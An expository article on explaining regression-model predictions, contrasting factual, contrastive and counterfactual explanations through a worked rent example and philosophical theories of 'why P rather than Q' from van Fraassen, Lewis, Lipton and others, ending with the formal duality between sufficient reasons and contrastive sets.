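# Factual and counterfactual explanations for regression models: asking "why P rather than Q" of a predicted number

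## Explaining a number: factual, contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A regression model f is a function, usually learned from past data, that takes a description of a case and returns a real number, such as the price of a house, the energy of a molecule, or the age of a person in a photograph. The items in the description are the model's features, their values make up the input x, and the number returned is the prediction f(x). A classifier instead assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "loan approved" and "loan refused". Both kinds of model can be too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain to people why a model gave a particular output.

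An explanation of a predicted number can be factual, contrastive or counterfactual. A factual explanation describes what about the actual input produced the output. A contrastive explanation describes why the output was this one rather than a stated alternative. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output in a given way. *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* distinguishes the last two in much the same way: contrastive explanations concern why the output is not different, and counterfactual ones concern how it could change.

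Most research on explanations has dealt with classifiers. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, report that people explaining regression models have usually borrowed methods from classification, often without adjusting them, and advise against this. Their main reason is that a person who asks about a predicted number normally has another number in mind, and the right answer depends on that other number.

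### The rent model and Anna's flat

The model below is an invention, small enough to check by hand. It predicts the monthly rent of a flat in euros:

rent = 150 + 9 × area + 60 × balcony + 40 × condition

Area is the floor space in square metres, from 40 to 100. Balcony is 1 if the flat has one and 0 if not. Condition is a grade from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Anna wants to rent out a 70 m² flat with no balcony, in condition 3, so her input is (70, 0, 3) and the model predicts 900 euros. She had expected 1,000.

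A factual explanation of the 900 euros lists what her flat's features contribute: 630 euros from the area, 120 from the condition and nothing from the balcony, on top of a base amount of 150 that every flat receives. Such a list, with one amount per feature, is an attribution. Stepin (2023), in *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes factual explanations more generally, as accounts in terms of the features of the case that led to the prediction. They need not be numerical. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests on the features, so one can read the explanation from the path the case took through the tree.

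The list is correct, but it does little to explain what puzzles Anna, the difference between two numbers. The list's largest item is the 630 euros for area, and a flat of the same size that rented for 1,000 euros would have that item too. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives the general form of her question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact (what happened) and Q is the foil (what did not happen, which the questioner contrasts with P). His example is a classifier that labels a picture as a crow. Beak, feathers and wings are good reasons for the label "crow" but poor reasons for "crow" rather than "magpie", since a magpie has them too. A good answer would mention the magpie's white colouring, which meets the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that the answer cite a difference between the two cases.

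In regression, the fact is the prediction f(x), and the foil is a number, the reference value ỹ. The difference f(x) − ỹ is the gap, and a contrastive explanation has to account only for this gap. Anna's gap is 900 − 1,000 = −100 euros. The missing balcony accounts for 60 euros of it and a condition one grade too low for the other 40, so the explanation no longer includes area.

Anna may also want to know what would have brought the prediction up to 1,000. One correct answer is that the prediction would be 1,000 if the flat had a balcony and condition 4. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the changed flat, (70, 1, 4), is the counterfactual input x′. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this form for people subject to automated decisions. In their loan example, a lender turns down an applicant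 with an income of £30,000 but would have agreed at £45,000. Their general definition is about scores, so it also fits a predicted number without changes. In their template, score p came out because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had had certain other values, with everything else constant, the score would have been p′. The first half is a small factual explanation, and only the second half is counterfactual.

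| | Anna's flat | Amount in the 900 euros | A flat predicted at 1,000 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base amount | – | 150 | – | 0 |
| Area | 70 m² | 630 | 70 m² | 0 |
| Balcony | none | 0 | yes | −60 |
| Condition | 3 | 120 | 4 | −40 |
| Total | | 900 | | −100 |

The flat with a balcony and condition 4 is one of many with a prediction of 1,000. A flat of about 81.1 m², otherwise like Anna's, has the same prediction, as does one of 70 m² without a balcony in condition 5.5. Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest change as the ideal, but they add that several different counterfactuals may be more useful to a person than the single closest one. Plausibility and recourse both matter when choosing among them. Plausibility is the degree to which a counterfactual input resembles real data. Condition 5.5 is implausible because no such grade exists. Recourse is action by which a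 person could obtain a different outcome. Anna can renovate, but she can hardly add 11 m² to her flat.

All these statements are about the model. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a person's beliefs. If someone trusts another person only because that person is a Capricorn, it is true that they would not trust that person without the star sign, whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty. Similarly, Anna's counterfactual would remain true of the model even if tenants in her city did not care about balconies.

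### Contrast without a changed input

The table uses the flat (70, 1, 4) in both the contrastive and the counterfactual explanation, so the two are easy to mistake for each other. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) and *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) both criticize the literature for confusing them.

The arithmetic of the last column shows where they part. Letzgus and colleagues start from a linear model, in which each feature i has a fixed weight wᵢ. Subtract the reference value from the model to get g(x) = f(x) − ỹ, and pick a reference input x̃, which is an input whose prediction equals ỹ (some papers call it a root point, because g is zero there). Each feature then receives the amount

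Rᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

and the amounts add up to the gap. With (70, 1, 4) as the reference input, the balcony receives 60 × (0 − 1) = −60 and the condition 40 × (3 − 4) = −40. But the flat of 81.1 m² is an equally good reference input, and with it the area receives the whole −100. Since any single choice may bias the result, one option that Letzgus and colleagues describe is to average over several reference inputs. The average of these two gives −50 for area, −30 for the balcony and −20 for condition.

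That contrastive explanation is complete, because it accounts for the whole gap between 900 and 1,000 euros. But it does not describe a changed flat that Anna could look at, and trying to derive one from it gives a flat with half a balcony. An attribution of the gap can therefore be contrastive without being counterfactual. Miller's crow is similar, because the remark about white colouring does not describe an altered picture that the classifier would label "magpie".

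It is less clear whether an explanation can be counterfactual without being contrastive. Stepin treats counterfactual explanations as a sub-group of contrastive ones, and so do Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) in *Getting a CLUE*, a paper on explaining a model's uncertainty. But suppose an explanation states, truly, that the prediction would be 960 euros with a balcony. This describes a changed input but leaves the question "why not 1,000?" partly unanswered. The explanation stays in the sub-group if 960 is the foil, but then any number becomes a foil as soon as someone mentions it. This problem cannot arise with a two-class classifier, because any change of input that alters the output must produce the other class. This is probably one reason why researchers in a field that developed around classifiers could treat "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as interchangeable for so long.

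The two kinds of explanation are also easy to confuse because both involve something hypothetical. Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), distinguishes a hypothetical cause, which did not operate, from the hypothetical outcome in a contrastive question, which did not occur. Some authors call the foil "the counterfactual case". For Anna, the hypothetical outcome is the 1,000 euros and the hypothetical cause is the flat with a balcony.

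### Other uses of the same words

"Factual" has at least four other meanings in recent papers. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes LORE, a method that grows a small decision tree around the case and extracts both factual and counterfactual explanations from it as rules. In *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2025), a factual explanation is the smallest subset of the feature values that still yields the observed output. In *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), "the factual" is the patient whose prediction someone wants to explain, not an explanation.

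The remaining usage, in *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023), changes the numbers as well as the meaning of "factual". Its factual explanation attaches a weight to each condition that the case meets, and its counterfactual explanation lists alternative feature values with the prediction to expect under each. In the classification method that the paper extends to regression, a feature's weight is the prediction minus the average of the predictions for other values of that feature. For Anna's condition grade, the other values 1, 2, 4 and 5 would give 820, 860, 940 and 980 euros. These average 900, the same as her prediction, so the weight of her condition is zero. Her balcony, with only one other value to compare, has a weight of −60. The factual list above had 120 euros for condition and nothing for the balcony. Both sets of figures are correct,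 but they measure different things, because the weights of Löfström and colleagues already compare the case with other feature values, even though nobody has stated a foil.

"Counterfactual" has a stronger sense in causal inference, the study of what would happen under interventions, than in interpretability. According to Antorán and colleagues, researchers in causal inference assume something about how the variables depend on one another and let a change in one variable carry through to the rest, while researchers in interpretability change the model's inputs without making explicit causal assumptions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the causal sense by three steps in a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from others and from unobserved noise. Abduction adjusts the noise to fit the observations, action sets the chosen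 variable to its new value, and prediction computes the outcome with the adjusted noise.

Suppose that the rent formula also describes how real rents arise, that building a balcony takes 5 m² from the living room, and that Anna's flat actually rents for 930 euros because of a view that no feature records. Abduction attributes the extra 30 euros to the flat itself. Action raises the condition to 4 and adds the balcony, which reduces the area to 65 m². Prediction then gives 955 + 30 = 985 euros. A counterfactual explanation in the weaker sense, the usual one in XAI, still gives 1,000 euros, because it concerns only what the model would return for the input (70, 1, 4).

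### Why regression supplies no foil

A classifier's set of classes supplies the foils, the alternatives to the actual output. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the alternative is approval, and the applicant need not specify it. With more than two classes, the questioner may have to say which alternative she means, such as magpie or emu, but she picks from a short list. The decision boundary, where the classifier's output switches from one class to another, is also a natural place to measure from.

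A regression model has neither the list nor the boundary. Anna's prediction of 900 could be contrasted with any other real number. Letzgus and colleagues therefore want the user to specify a reference value in the question, whether it comes from an expectation, as Anna's does, or from another source. They show how this value changes the explanation with an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 and the higher bid sets the price. If the price is measured from zero, each bidder accounts for roughly half of the 1,100. If it is measured from the seller's minimum price of 1,000, the first bidder accounts for the entire surplus of 100. An explanation with no stated reference value can still depend on one, since many attribution methods implicitly measure from zero.

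Letzgus and colleagues object to avoiding the difficulty by turning the number into a class and explaining why Anna's rent is "below 1,000" rather than "1,000 or above", because many different functions share that boundary. Where P is the predicted rent, P²/1,000 exceeds 1,000 exactly when P does, and so does tanh(P − 1,000) + 1,000, where tanh flattens out at −1 and 1. At Anna's 900 euros, they give 810 and 999. The gap from 1,000 would be −190 euros under the first and −1 under the second, and the class "below 1,000" gives no reason to prefer either to the true −100. The conversion also loses a useful unit, since attributions of a predicted rent are in euros, while those of a classifier's internal score have no unit that means much to anyone.

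Counterfactual explanations run into a separate trouble. The usual definition for classifiers, which *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* repeats, asks for the input closest to x that has a different output. For Anna there is no such input. A flat of 70.01 m² has a prediction of 900.09 euros, which is different from 900; a flat of 70.005 m² is closer and still different; and one can go on halving. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, make this their starting point. Classes are discrete, so it is never in doubt whether the output has changed. A real-valued output can change under an arbitrarily small change of input, and a counterfactual that takes advantage of this tells nobody anything. (Not every regression model behaves this way everywhere. A decision tree with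 numbers at its leaves returns the same rent over a whole range of areas and then jumps.)

Someone therefore has to state which outputs count as different enough. Spooner and colleagues call these outputs the target set. For a classifier, it is by convention some or all of the classes other than the predicted one. For Anna, it could be exactly 1,000 euros, everything from 1,000 upwards, or an interval such as 980 to 1,020, and the choice affects the advice. Raising the condition to 5 and changing nothing else gives 980 euros, which is in the interval but not in the other two target sets. Palar and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals are still possible in regression once someone defines a target value, but they find the result often less intuitive than a flipped label.

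## Philosophical accounts of "why P rather than Q"

Philosophers of science took up contrastive questions partly because they had trouble with plain ones. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation was long the leading one, held that an explanation must give good grounds for believing that the event occurs, either by implying it or by making it highly probable. Only people who have had untreated syphilis get paresis, a late complication of the disease, but few of them do. So if Smith has paresis, his syphilis does not explain it by Hempel's standard, because it did not make paresis highly probable. But if Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis is a good explanation of why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. A contrast can therefore have an explanation even when, by Hempel's standard, the fact alone has none.

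### The contrast class

Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued in *The Scientific Image* that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that the words "why P?" do not settle which question someone is asking. In his example, a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, and the doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis. If someone asks about the same man just after learning that everyone in his country club has untreated syphilis, the doctor has no answer. The two questions have different contrast classes, the sets of alternatives that the questioners have in mind, which are the mother's sons in the first case and the club's members in the second.

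For van Fraassen, a why-question has three parts: the topic P, the contrast class X (which includes P), and a relevance relation R, which specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants. Someone who asks why blood circulates, for example, may want a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (the tissues need oxygen). The question presupposes that P is true, that everything else in X is false, and that there is at least one true reason of the right kind. If Peter and Paul both have paresis, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has it.

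The best-known illustration comes from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery shops. The exchange is apocryphal, as the blog post *50 words for snow 6* notes. Like the priest, Anna would get an answer to a different question if she were told that 70 m² costs more than 40 m².

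One of van Fraassen's own examples is about a number. Hot copper at 60 °C goes into water at 20 °C, and both settle at 22.5 °C "rather than some other temperature". The heat lost by the copper equals the heat gained by the water, so

0.1 × 2 × (60 − T) = 1 × 3 × (T − 20)

where 0.1 and 1 are the specific heats and 2 and 3 the masses. Only T = 22.5 solves the equation, so the calculation rules out all other temperatures at once. Van Fraassen gives his highest marks to an answer that implies P and the falsity of every alternative.

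Anna's rent formula would get the same rating, since it implies 900 and excludes every other number, including 1,000. But reciting the formula would not tell her what her flat lacks. With a deterministic model, the full calculation rates equally well whatever alternatives are in the contrast class, so the class barely affects which answer is best. To capture what Anna is asking, van Fraassen would have to include her interest in the relevance relation, which he leaves to the context.

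The contrast class matters more when nothing implies P. A good answer must then favour P over its rivals by redistributing the probabilities. In van Fraassen's example there are 1,000 alternatives, and ten of them, including P, start with a probability of 0.099 each. After the answer, P has a probability of 0.090 and each of the others about 0.001. P is slightly less probable than before, but it is now far more probable than any rival. Van Fraassen gives no formula for how much an answer favours P, and says he is less confident in this part of his theory than in the rest.

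### Differences between causal histories

David Lewis (1986) holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, the enormous branching structure of events that led up to it. Nobody could convey all of it, so questioners need ways to indicate which part they want, and a contrast is one of these. Someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" wants information about P's causal history that would not also have applied to Q's if Q had happened instead. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains doesn't answer the question, because it would have been part of the history of a visit to any of the four.

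Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects with a variant of the example in which Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would then no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. The test is even worse when the fact and the foil could both have happened. Smith's syphilis could never have caused Jones's paresis, so by Lewis's test it explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, even if Jones had syphilis too.

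Lipton shows that repairing the test by asking about kinds of event, such as invitations in general, would exclude too much. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, a trip to Oxford would also have had an invitation in its history. The repaired test therefore rejects the Monash invitation as an explanation, even when Monash was the only university to invite him.

*Contrastive Explanation* (1990) sets out Lipton's own proposal, the difference condition. Under this condition, someone who explains why P rather than Q must cite something that caused P, and no corresponding event may have occurred in the history of not-Q. In the Smith and Jones example, not-Q is the fact that Jones does not have paresis, and its history is Jones's medical history. Smith's syphilis is a cause of his paresis, and Jones's history contains no syphilis, so the condition is met. If Jones had also had syphilis, the condition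 would not be met, as it should not be. In the Monash case, the absent event is an invitation from Oxford.

Lewis compares what happened with what would have happened, whereas Lipton's difference condition compares two actual things. Lipton models it on John Stuart Mill's method of difference for discovering causes. Mill's investigator compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and infers that the circumstance in which they differ is a cause.

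The word "corresponding" matters because not every absence helps to explain the contrast. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help to explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. Lipton thinks it is usually clear in practice which absence matters, but admits he has no principled definition. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, by Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), addresses the closely related puzzle of why only a few of the countless things absent from a situation explain anything.

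A model with a fixed list of features makes this easier. Anna's flat has no balcony, swimming pool or sea view, but of these only the balcony is a feature in the model. The natural counterpart of a feature's value in one flat is the value of the same feature in another.

Lipton also leaves open whether the absent event must be one that would have caused the foil, and what to do when there are several differences and some counteract others. These philosophers mostly test their accounts against intuitions about very short stories. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, observes that Lipton means his theory to cover how scientists interpret experiments but does little close reading of experimental work.

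### Is the contrast a separate question?

Dennis Temple argued in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988) that "P rather than Q" is equivalent to "P and not-Q". If he is right, contrastive questions need no theory of their own. The view is tempting for predicted numbers because one can explain why the prediction is 900 euros and then point out that it cannot also be 1,000.

Lipton calls this two-step procedure the exclusion model and objects that it cannot handle compatible foils, because Smith's having paresis did not prevent Jones from having it too. He argues that it also fails for incompatible foils, because any explanation of P would then explain equally well why P occurred rather than any of them. If Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams do particularly well and Christie does not, the altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why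 Johnson rather than Williams did.

The second objection applies directly to predicted rents. The missing balcony helps explain why Anna's prediction is 900 rather than 1,000, but not why it is 900 rather than 800, since a balcony would have moved the prediction further from 800.

A defender of Temple could reply that there is only one explanation and the foil merely affects which part of it is worth mentioning. Paresis looks harder for Temple to handle. If "Smith rather than Jones" means "Smith and not Jones", an explanation of the contrast should include an explanation of Smith's paresis, and by Hempel's standard there is none. Lewis would say there is one, because the syphilis is part of the paresis's causal history and an explanation only needs to give information about that history. So whether paresis refutes the reduction depends on what an explanation of a plain fact must provide.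 John Carroll and Christopher Hitchcock, among others, hold that explaining a contrast consists at least partly in explaining the plain fact.

Lewis also thinks the reverse of the paresis case occurs, where the fact has an explanation but the contrast does not. A chance event, such as the decay of a uranium atom, has a causal history that one can describe. But if the atom had not decayed just then, its history up to that point would have been exactly the same, so nothing in that history explains why it decayed then rather than later.

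Hitchcock is less pessimistic about chance. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996), he gives a probabilistic account of contrast based on screening off. A fact screens off A from P if, given that fact, A makes no difference to the probability of P. Someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" assumes that one of the two happened. On this approach, A helps to explain the contrast only if it still makes a difference to the probability of P given that assumption.

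Suppose, for example, that Lewis's liking for places with good friends raises his chance of visiting Melbourne from 2% to 10%, and does the same for Oxford. If he went to one of the two, the chance that it was Melbourne is 50% with or without the liking, so the liking does not explain the contrast. Now suppose that the invitation raises the chance of Melbourne from 10% to 60% and leaves Oxford at 10%. If he went to one of the two, the chance that it was Melbourne rises from 50% to about 86%. The invitation therefore explains the contrast, even though he might still have gone to Oxford. Later, in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999), Hitchcock argued that anyone who accepts explanations of chance events should accept contrastive ones too.

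The remaining dispute is whether every explanation is contrastive. Van Fraassen builds a contrast class into every why-question. Khalifa, a self-described contrastivist, points out that the question of why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry has a very different answer from the question of why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Lewis accepts non-contrastive why-questions as well as contrastive ones.

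Michael Strevens (2008) argues against contrastivism roughly as follows. If all explanations are contrastive, then "why P?" must mean "why P rather than not-P?". Answering that requires explaining why not-P did not occur. But for not-P not to occur is just for P to occur, so a plain explanation of P is needed after all. The weak step is the requirement to explain why the foil did not occur. Anyone who accepts the difference condition can reject this requirement, since the condition requires only a difference between two histories.

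The foil "not-P" has a more practical drawback. Lipton observes that an event can fail to happen in so many ways that it is often unclear what would have been different if it had not happened. This is especially true of numbers, because "not 900" covers both 899.99 and 2,000. A contrastivist can use "not-P" to make Anna's plain question contrastive, but this does not make it easier to answer. A foil that is already there may be more helpful, such as the zero from which many attributions are implicitly measured.

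### Two values of one quantity

The difference condition works best when there are two actual cases, one with the effect and one without. Lipton concedes that some good contrastive explanations lack a second case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature did not rise, so he says the notion of a corresponding event "gets no purchase".

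"Why 900 rather than 1,000?" is a question of the same kind. There is one flat and one prediction, and the 1,000 euros exist only in Anna's expectation. One could still apply the difference condition by treating another value of the same feature as the corresponding event. The lack of a balcony is then a cause of the 900, and the balcony is the absent counterpart. But the area of 81.1 m² and the flat condition of 5.5 that would also give 1,000 are absent too, and the difference condition doesn't determine which of these to cite without a reference input.

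Even then, Lipton's condition only identifies the features that differ. A difference of a tenth of a square metre counts as much as a missing balcony, although the first accounts for 90 cents and the second for 60 euros. Lipton designed the condition for causes that are either present or absent. A cause that is a magnitude is usually present in both cases, but in different amounts.

Lipton suggests that when we ask why something happened, we often want to know what would have been different earlier if it had not happened. That question is usually too vague to answer, and a foil makes it less vague in two ways. First, it narrows the question, because "if Johnson had lost to Christie" is more definite than "if Johnson had lost". Garfinkel calls this a limited negation. Second, a foil that is an actual case fixes part of the past. When we compare Smith with Jones, we hold constant everything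 their histories have in common, including similarities we do not know about.

A reference value focuses Anna's question on 1,000 euros but does not fix any feature of her flat, so the area, the balcony and the condition can all still vary. If she instead compared her flat with a neighbour's that had a prediction of 1,000 euros, the comparison would fix whatever features the two flats share.

Hitchcock encountered the problem of magnitudes in his work on probabilistic causation, where theories compare the probability of an effect when its cause is present with its probability when the cause is absent. In his dissertation, *Probabilistic Causation in Scientific Explanation*, he objects that a cause can be present or absent in many ways, and the probability of the effect may differ between them, so there is no single pair of probabilities to compare. In *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of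 Causal Relevance* (1993), he therefore takes causal claims to convey information about a whole function, which gives the probability of the effect under each possible condition.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) also relies on a function, but with interventions in place of probabilities. An intervention, roughly, changes one variable from outside, so that anything else that changes does so because of it. For Woodward, an explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, one needs a generalization that relates Y to another variable X, and the information that X has the value x. The generalization must give y when an intervention sets X to x, and must correctly give a different value y′ for at least one intervention that changes X to another value x′.

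One of his examples is the electric field near a long, straight, charged wire. Its strength is proportional to the charge per unit length and inversely proportional to the distance from the wire. Someone who knows this can work out the field for twice the charge or half the distance. The account deals with variables and their values from the start, so it doesn't require an event to be absent from any history.

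This suits a regression model very well. The rent formula gives 909 euros for a flat of 71 m², 940 for condition 4 and 960 with a balcony, so each answer comes with a direction and an amount. Someone who consults the model can also make the interventions, by typing in different values. (These are interventions on the model's input, not on the real flat.)

Woodward's requirement is easy to satisfy, however. The flat of 71 m² is enough to make the formula explanatory because its prediction of 909 euros differs from 900, although that prediction is of little interest to Anna. Her foil restricts the relevant changes to those for which y′ is 1,000. Woodward's account includes all of these changes but gives no reason to prefer one. The function therefore provides the amounts that the difference condition lacks, but someone still has to choose the flat to compare with.

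### From philosophy to artificial intelligence

Many researchers in artificial intelligence know this literature through Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller complained that researchers in the field mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. He surveyed more than 250 publications and drew four main conclusions. People ask why P happened instead of some Q. They select one or two causes, with certain biases, and do not expect a complete list. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities or statistical generalizations. Finally, explanation is a social exchange in which the explainer takes into account what the other person seems to believe.

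The first two conclusions fit together because a foil is one way to select among causes, as it is for Lewis. The third counts against using van Fraassen's or Hitchcock's probabilities to model which explanations satisfy people, but not against using them to define what explains what. Miller considers only everyday explanations of particular facts. Most of the studies he draws on concern people explaining things to each other, so experiments with models are needed to test how far their findings apply to predicted numbers.

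Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* turns philosophical accounts of contrastive explanation into formal definitions. The definitions use structural causal models, the systems of equations from causal inference, and build on an existing account of actual causes, which are roughly the settings of variables that made a particular event happen. The paper also gives two reasons for answering contrastive questions. The foil, Q, reveals what the questioner expected and therefore what they do not know, and a contrastive answer is easier to give and to understand than a full one.

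Miller distinguishes two questions that are often both phrased with "rather than". In "why P rather than Q?", the foil is a hypothetical outcome for the same case, as in the mercury example and Anna's original question. "Why P here but Q there?", which he calls bi-factual, contrasts the actual outcomes of two different cases. The Smith and Jones example is bi-factual, as is another of Lipton's examples, the famine that struck India but not other countries in the same year.

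In both definitions, the answer is a pair of settings of the same variables. One setting is part of a cause of the fact, P. The other must be part of a cause of Q. For a hypothetical foil, this cause occurs in a situation reached by intervening in the model, and in the bi-factual definition, it occurs in the second actual case. The two settings must differ on every variable, which is Miller's version of the difference condition.

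For "why 900 rather than 1,000?", one such pair is no balcony and condition 3, against a balcony and condition 4. Other pairs are equally correct. Now suppose Anna asks, "Why is my flat 900 when my neighbour's is 1,000?" The neighbour's flat has 90 m², no balcony and condition 1, and the model predicts 1,000 euros for it (150 + 810 + 0 + 40). Because this question specifies the second flat, only one pair is correct. The two flats differ in area and condition, so the pair is 70 m² and condition 3, against 90 m² and condition 1.

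The answer no longer includes the balcony, since neither flat has one. It includes the condition, because condition 3 is part of what makes Anna's prediction exactly 900. But her flat is in better condition than her neighbour's, which raises her rent. The smaller area accounts for −180 euros and the better condition for +80, giving the gap of −100. Lipton left open this case, where differences have opposite effects. Miller's definition correctly identifies both features but does not assign them amounts, so it does not show that only the area makes Anna's flat cheaper.

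## How factual and contrastive explanations are related in logic

A factual explanation can also guarantee an outcome. Anna's predicted rent is below 1,000 euros partly because the model predicts less than 1,000 for every 70 m² flat without a balcony, whatever its condition. This makes {area, balcony} a sufficient reason for the outcome "rent below 1,000". A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the outcome as long as they keep their actual values, and it is minimal, meaning that leaving out any one feature would remove the guarantee.

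The contrastive counterpart is a contrastive set, a minimal set of features that can alter the outcome by changing while all the others stay the same. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved for classifiers that a complete list of either kind determines the complete list of the other. (They call sufficient reasons "abductive explanations".)

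### Checking Anna's flat

In every check, we keep some features at Anna's values, let the others vary over their whole range, and find the highest rent that the model can return. In the rent model, the feature values that raise the rent most are 100 m², a balcony, and condition 5.

| Kept at Anna's values | Free to vary | Highest rent |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | area, balcony, condition | 1,310 |
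| area | balcony, condition | 1,040 |
| balcony | area, condition | 1,250 |
| condition | area, balcony | 1,230 |
| area, balcony | condition | 980 |
| area, condition | balcony | 960 |
| balcony, condition | area | 1,170 |
| area, balcony, condition | nothing | 900 |

The features in the first column guarantee a rent below 1,000 if the highest rent is below 1,000. This is true of {area, balcony}, {area, condition} and all three features together. The full set is not minimal, so Anna's flat has two sufficient reasons, {area, balcony} and {area, condition}.

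The features in the second column can alter the outcome if the highest rent is 1,000 or more. Area alone can alter it, since a flat of 100 m² would reach 1,170. A balcony alone gives 960 and a better condition alone gives 980, but together they can reach 1,040. The contrastive sets are therefore {area} and {balcony, condition}.

This calculation is easy because each feature adds its own amount to the rent, regardless of the others. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that for such models the calculation needs only the smallest and largest amount each feature can add. The features can then be ranked by how far they could move the prediction. In Anna's case, the area could add up to 270 euros, the condition 80 and the balcony 60, and the features in a contrastive set must together be able to add at least 100. For neural networks, the same checks can be computationally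 hard.

### The duality

A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa.

A set that hits both of Anna's contrastive sets, {area} and {balcony, condition}, must contain the area and at least one of the other two features. The minimal such sets are {area, balcony} and {area, condition}, which are her two sufficient reasons. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both sufficient reasons are her contrastive sets, because the area alone hits both and a set without the area needs both the balcony and the condition.

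The table shows why. In each row, either the highest rent stays below 1,000 and the fixed features guarantee the outcome, or the highest rent reaches 1,000 and changing the free features can alter the outcome. The guarantee therefore fails exactly when some contrastive set lies entirely among the free features, so a guarantee requires fixing at least one member of every contrastive set.

Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. Anna's three feature values contradict the statement "the rent is 1,000 or more". A sufficient reason is a minimal group of her values that contradicts the statement, and a contrastive set is a minimal group whose withdrawal removes the contradiction. The contradiction remains as long as any sufficient reason is intact, so a contrastive set must include at least one value from each sufficient reason.

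It follows that a feature forms a contrastive set by itself exactly when it belongs to every sufficient reason, as Anna's area does. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) states the duality for the smallest sets: the smallest hitting set of all the contrastive sets is a sufficient reason with the fewest possible features, and the same holds with the two kinds exchanged. A minimal set need not be a smallest one, since the contrastive set {balcony, condition} is minimal but {area} is smaller. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) says that contrastive sets coincide with counterfactual explanations if distance is the number of changed features. By that measure, Anna's best counterfactual changes her area, which is the one feature she can hardly alter.

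Ignatiev and colleagues also listed all explanations of both kinds for classifiers trained on six datasets. There were more contrastive sets than sufficient reasons, but the contrastive sets tended to be smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the dataset. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer contrastive sets because they are smaller, but did not test this on users. In another experiment, a classifier had to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, many single pixels at the edge of the image were each a contrastive set. The generator sometimes leaves grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on this flaw.

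The theorem requires the broadest possible foil, "not this outcome". It does not apply to "why a crow rather than a magpie?" if the classifier also has an "emu" class, because fixing enough features to rule out "magpie" may still leave "emu" possible. The duality also fails for the programs studied in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026), which run continuously and respond to events. The outcome there depends on both the system that generates the sequences of events and the property to be explained. Every contrastive explanation still overlaps with every sufficient reason, but the duality does not allow either list to be derived from the other.

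### Turning the number into a yes-or-no statement

The theorem applies to "rent below 1,000" because this outcome is either true or false of a flat. If the outcome were "the rent is 900", changing any one feature could alter it. Each feature would then be a contrastive set on its own, and the only sufficient reason would be all the flat's features together. That explanation would be correct but useless, because the same would be true of any flat in this model.

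*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) defines both kinds of explanation using a user-supplied test of whether two outputs are similar enough. A sufficient reason must keep the prediction similar to the original, and a contrastive set must be able to make it dissimilar. These definitions cover both classification and regression, but the explanations depend on the test.

If Anna's reference value is 950 instead of 1,000, for example, the rent in every row of the table except the last reaches it. Each feature on its own is then a contrastive set, and the only sufficient reason is all three features together, just as for "the rent is 900". If the reference value is 1,200, the two lists from the 1,000-euro question are swapped, so the sufficient reasons are {area} and {balcony, condition}, and the contrastive sets are {area, balcony} and {area, condition}.

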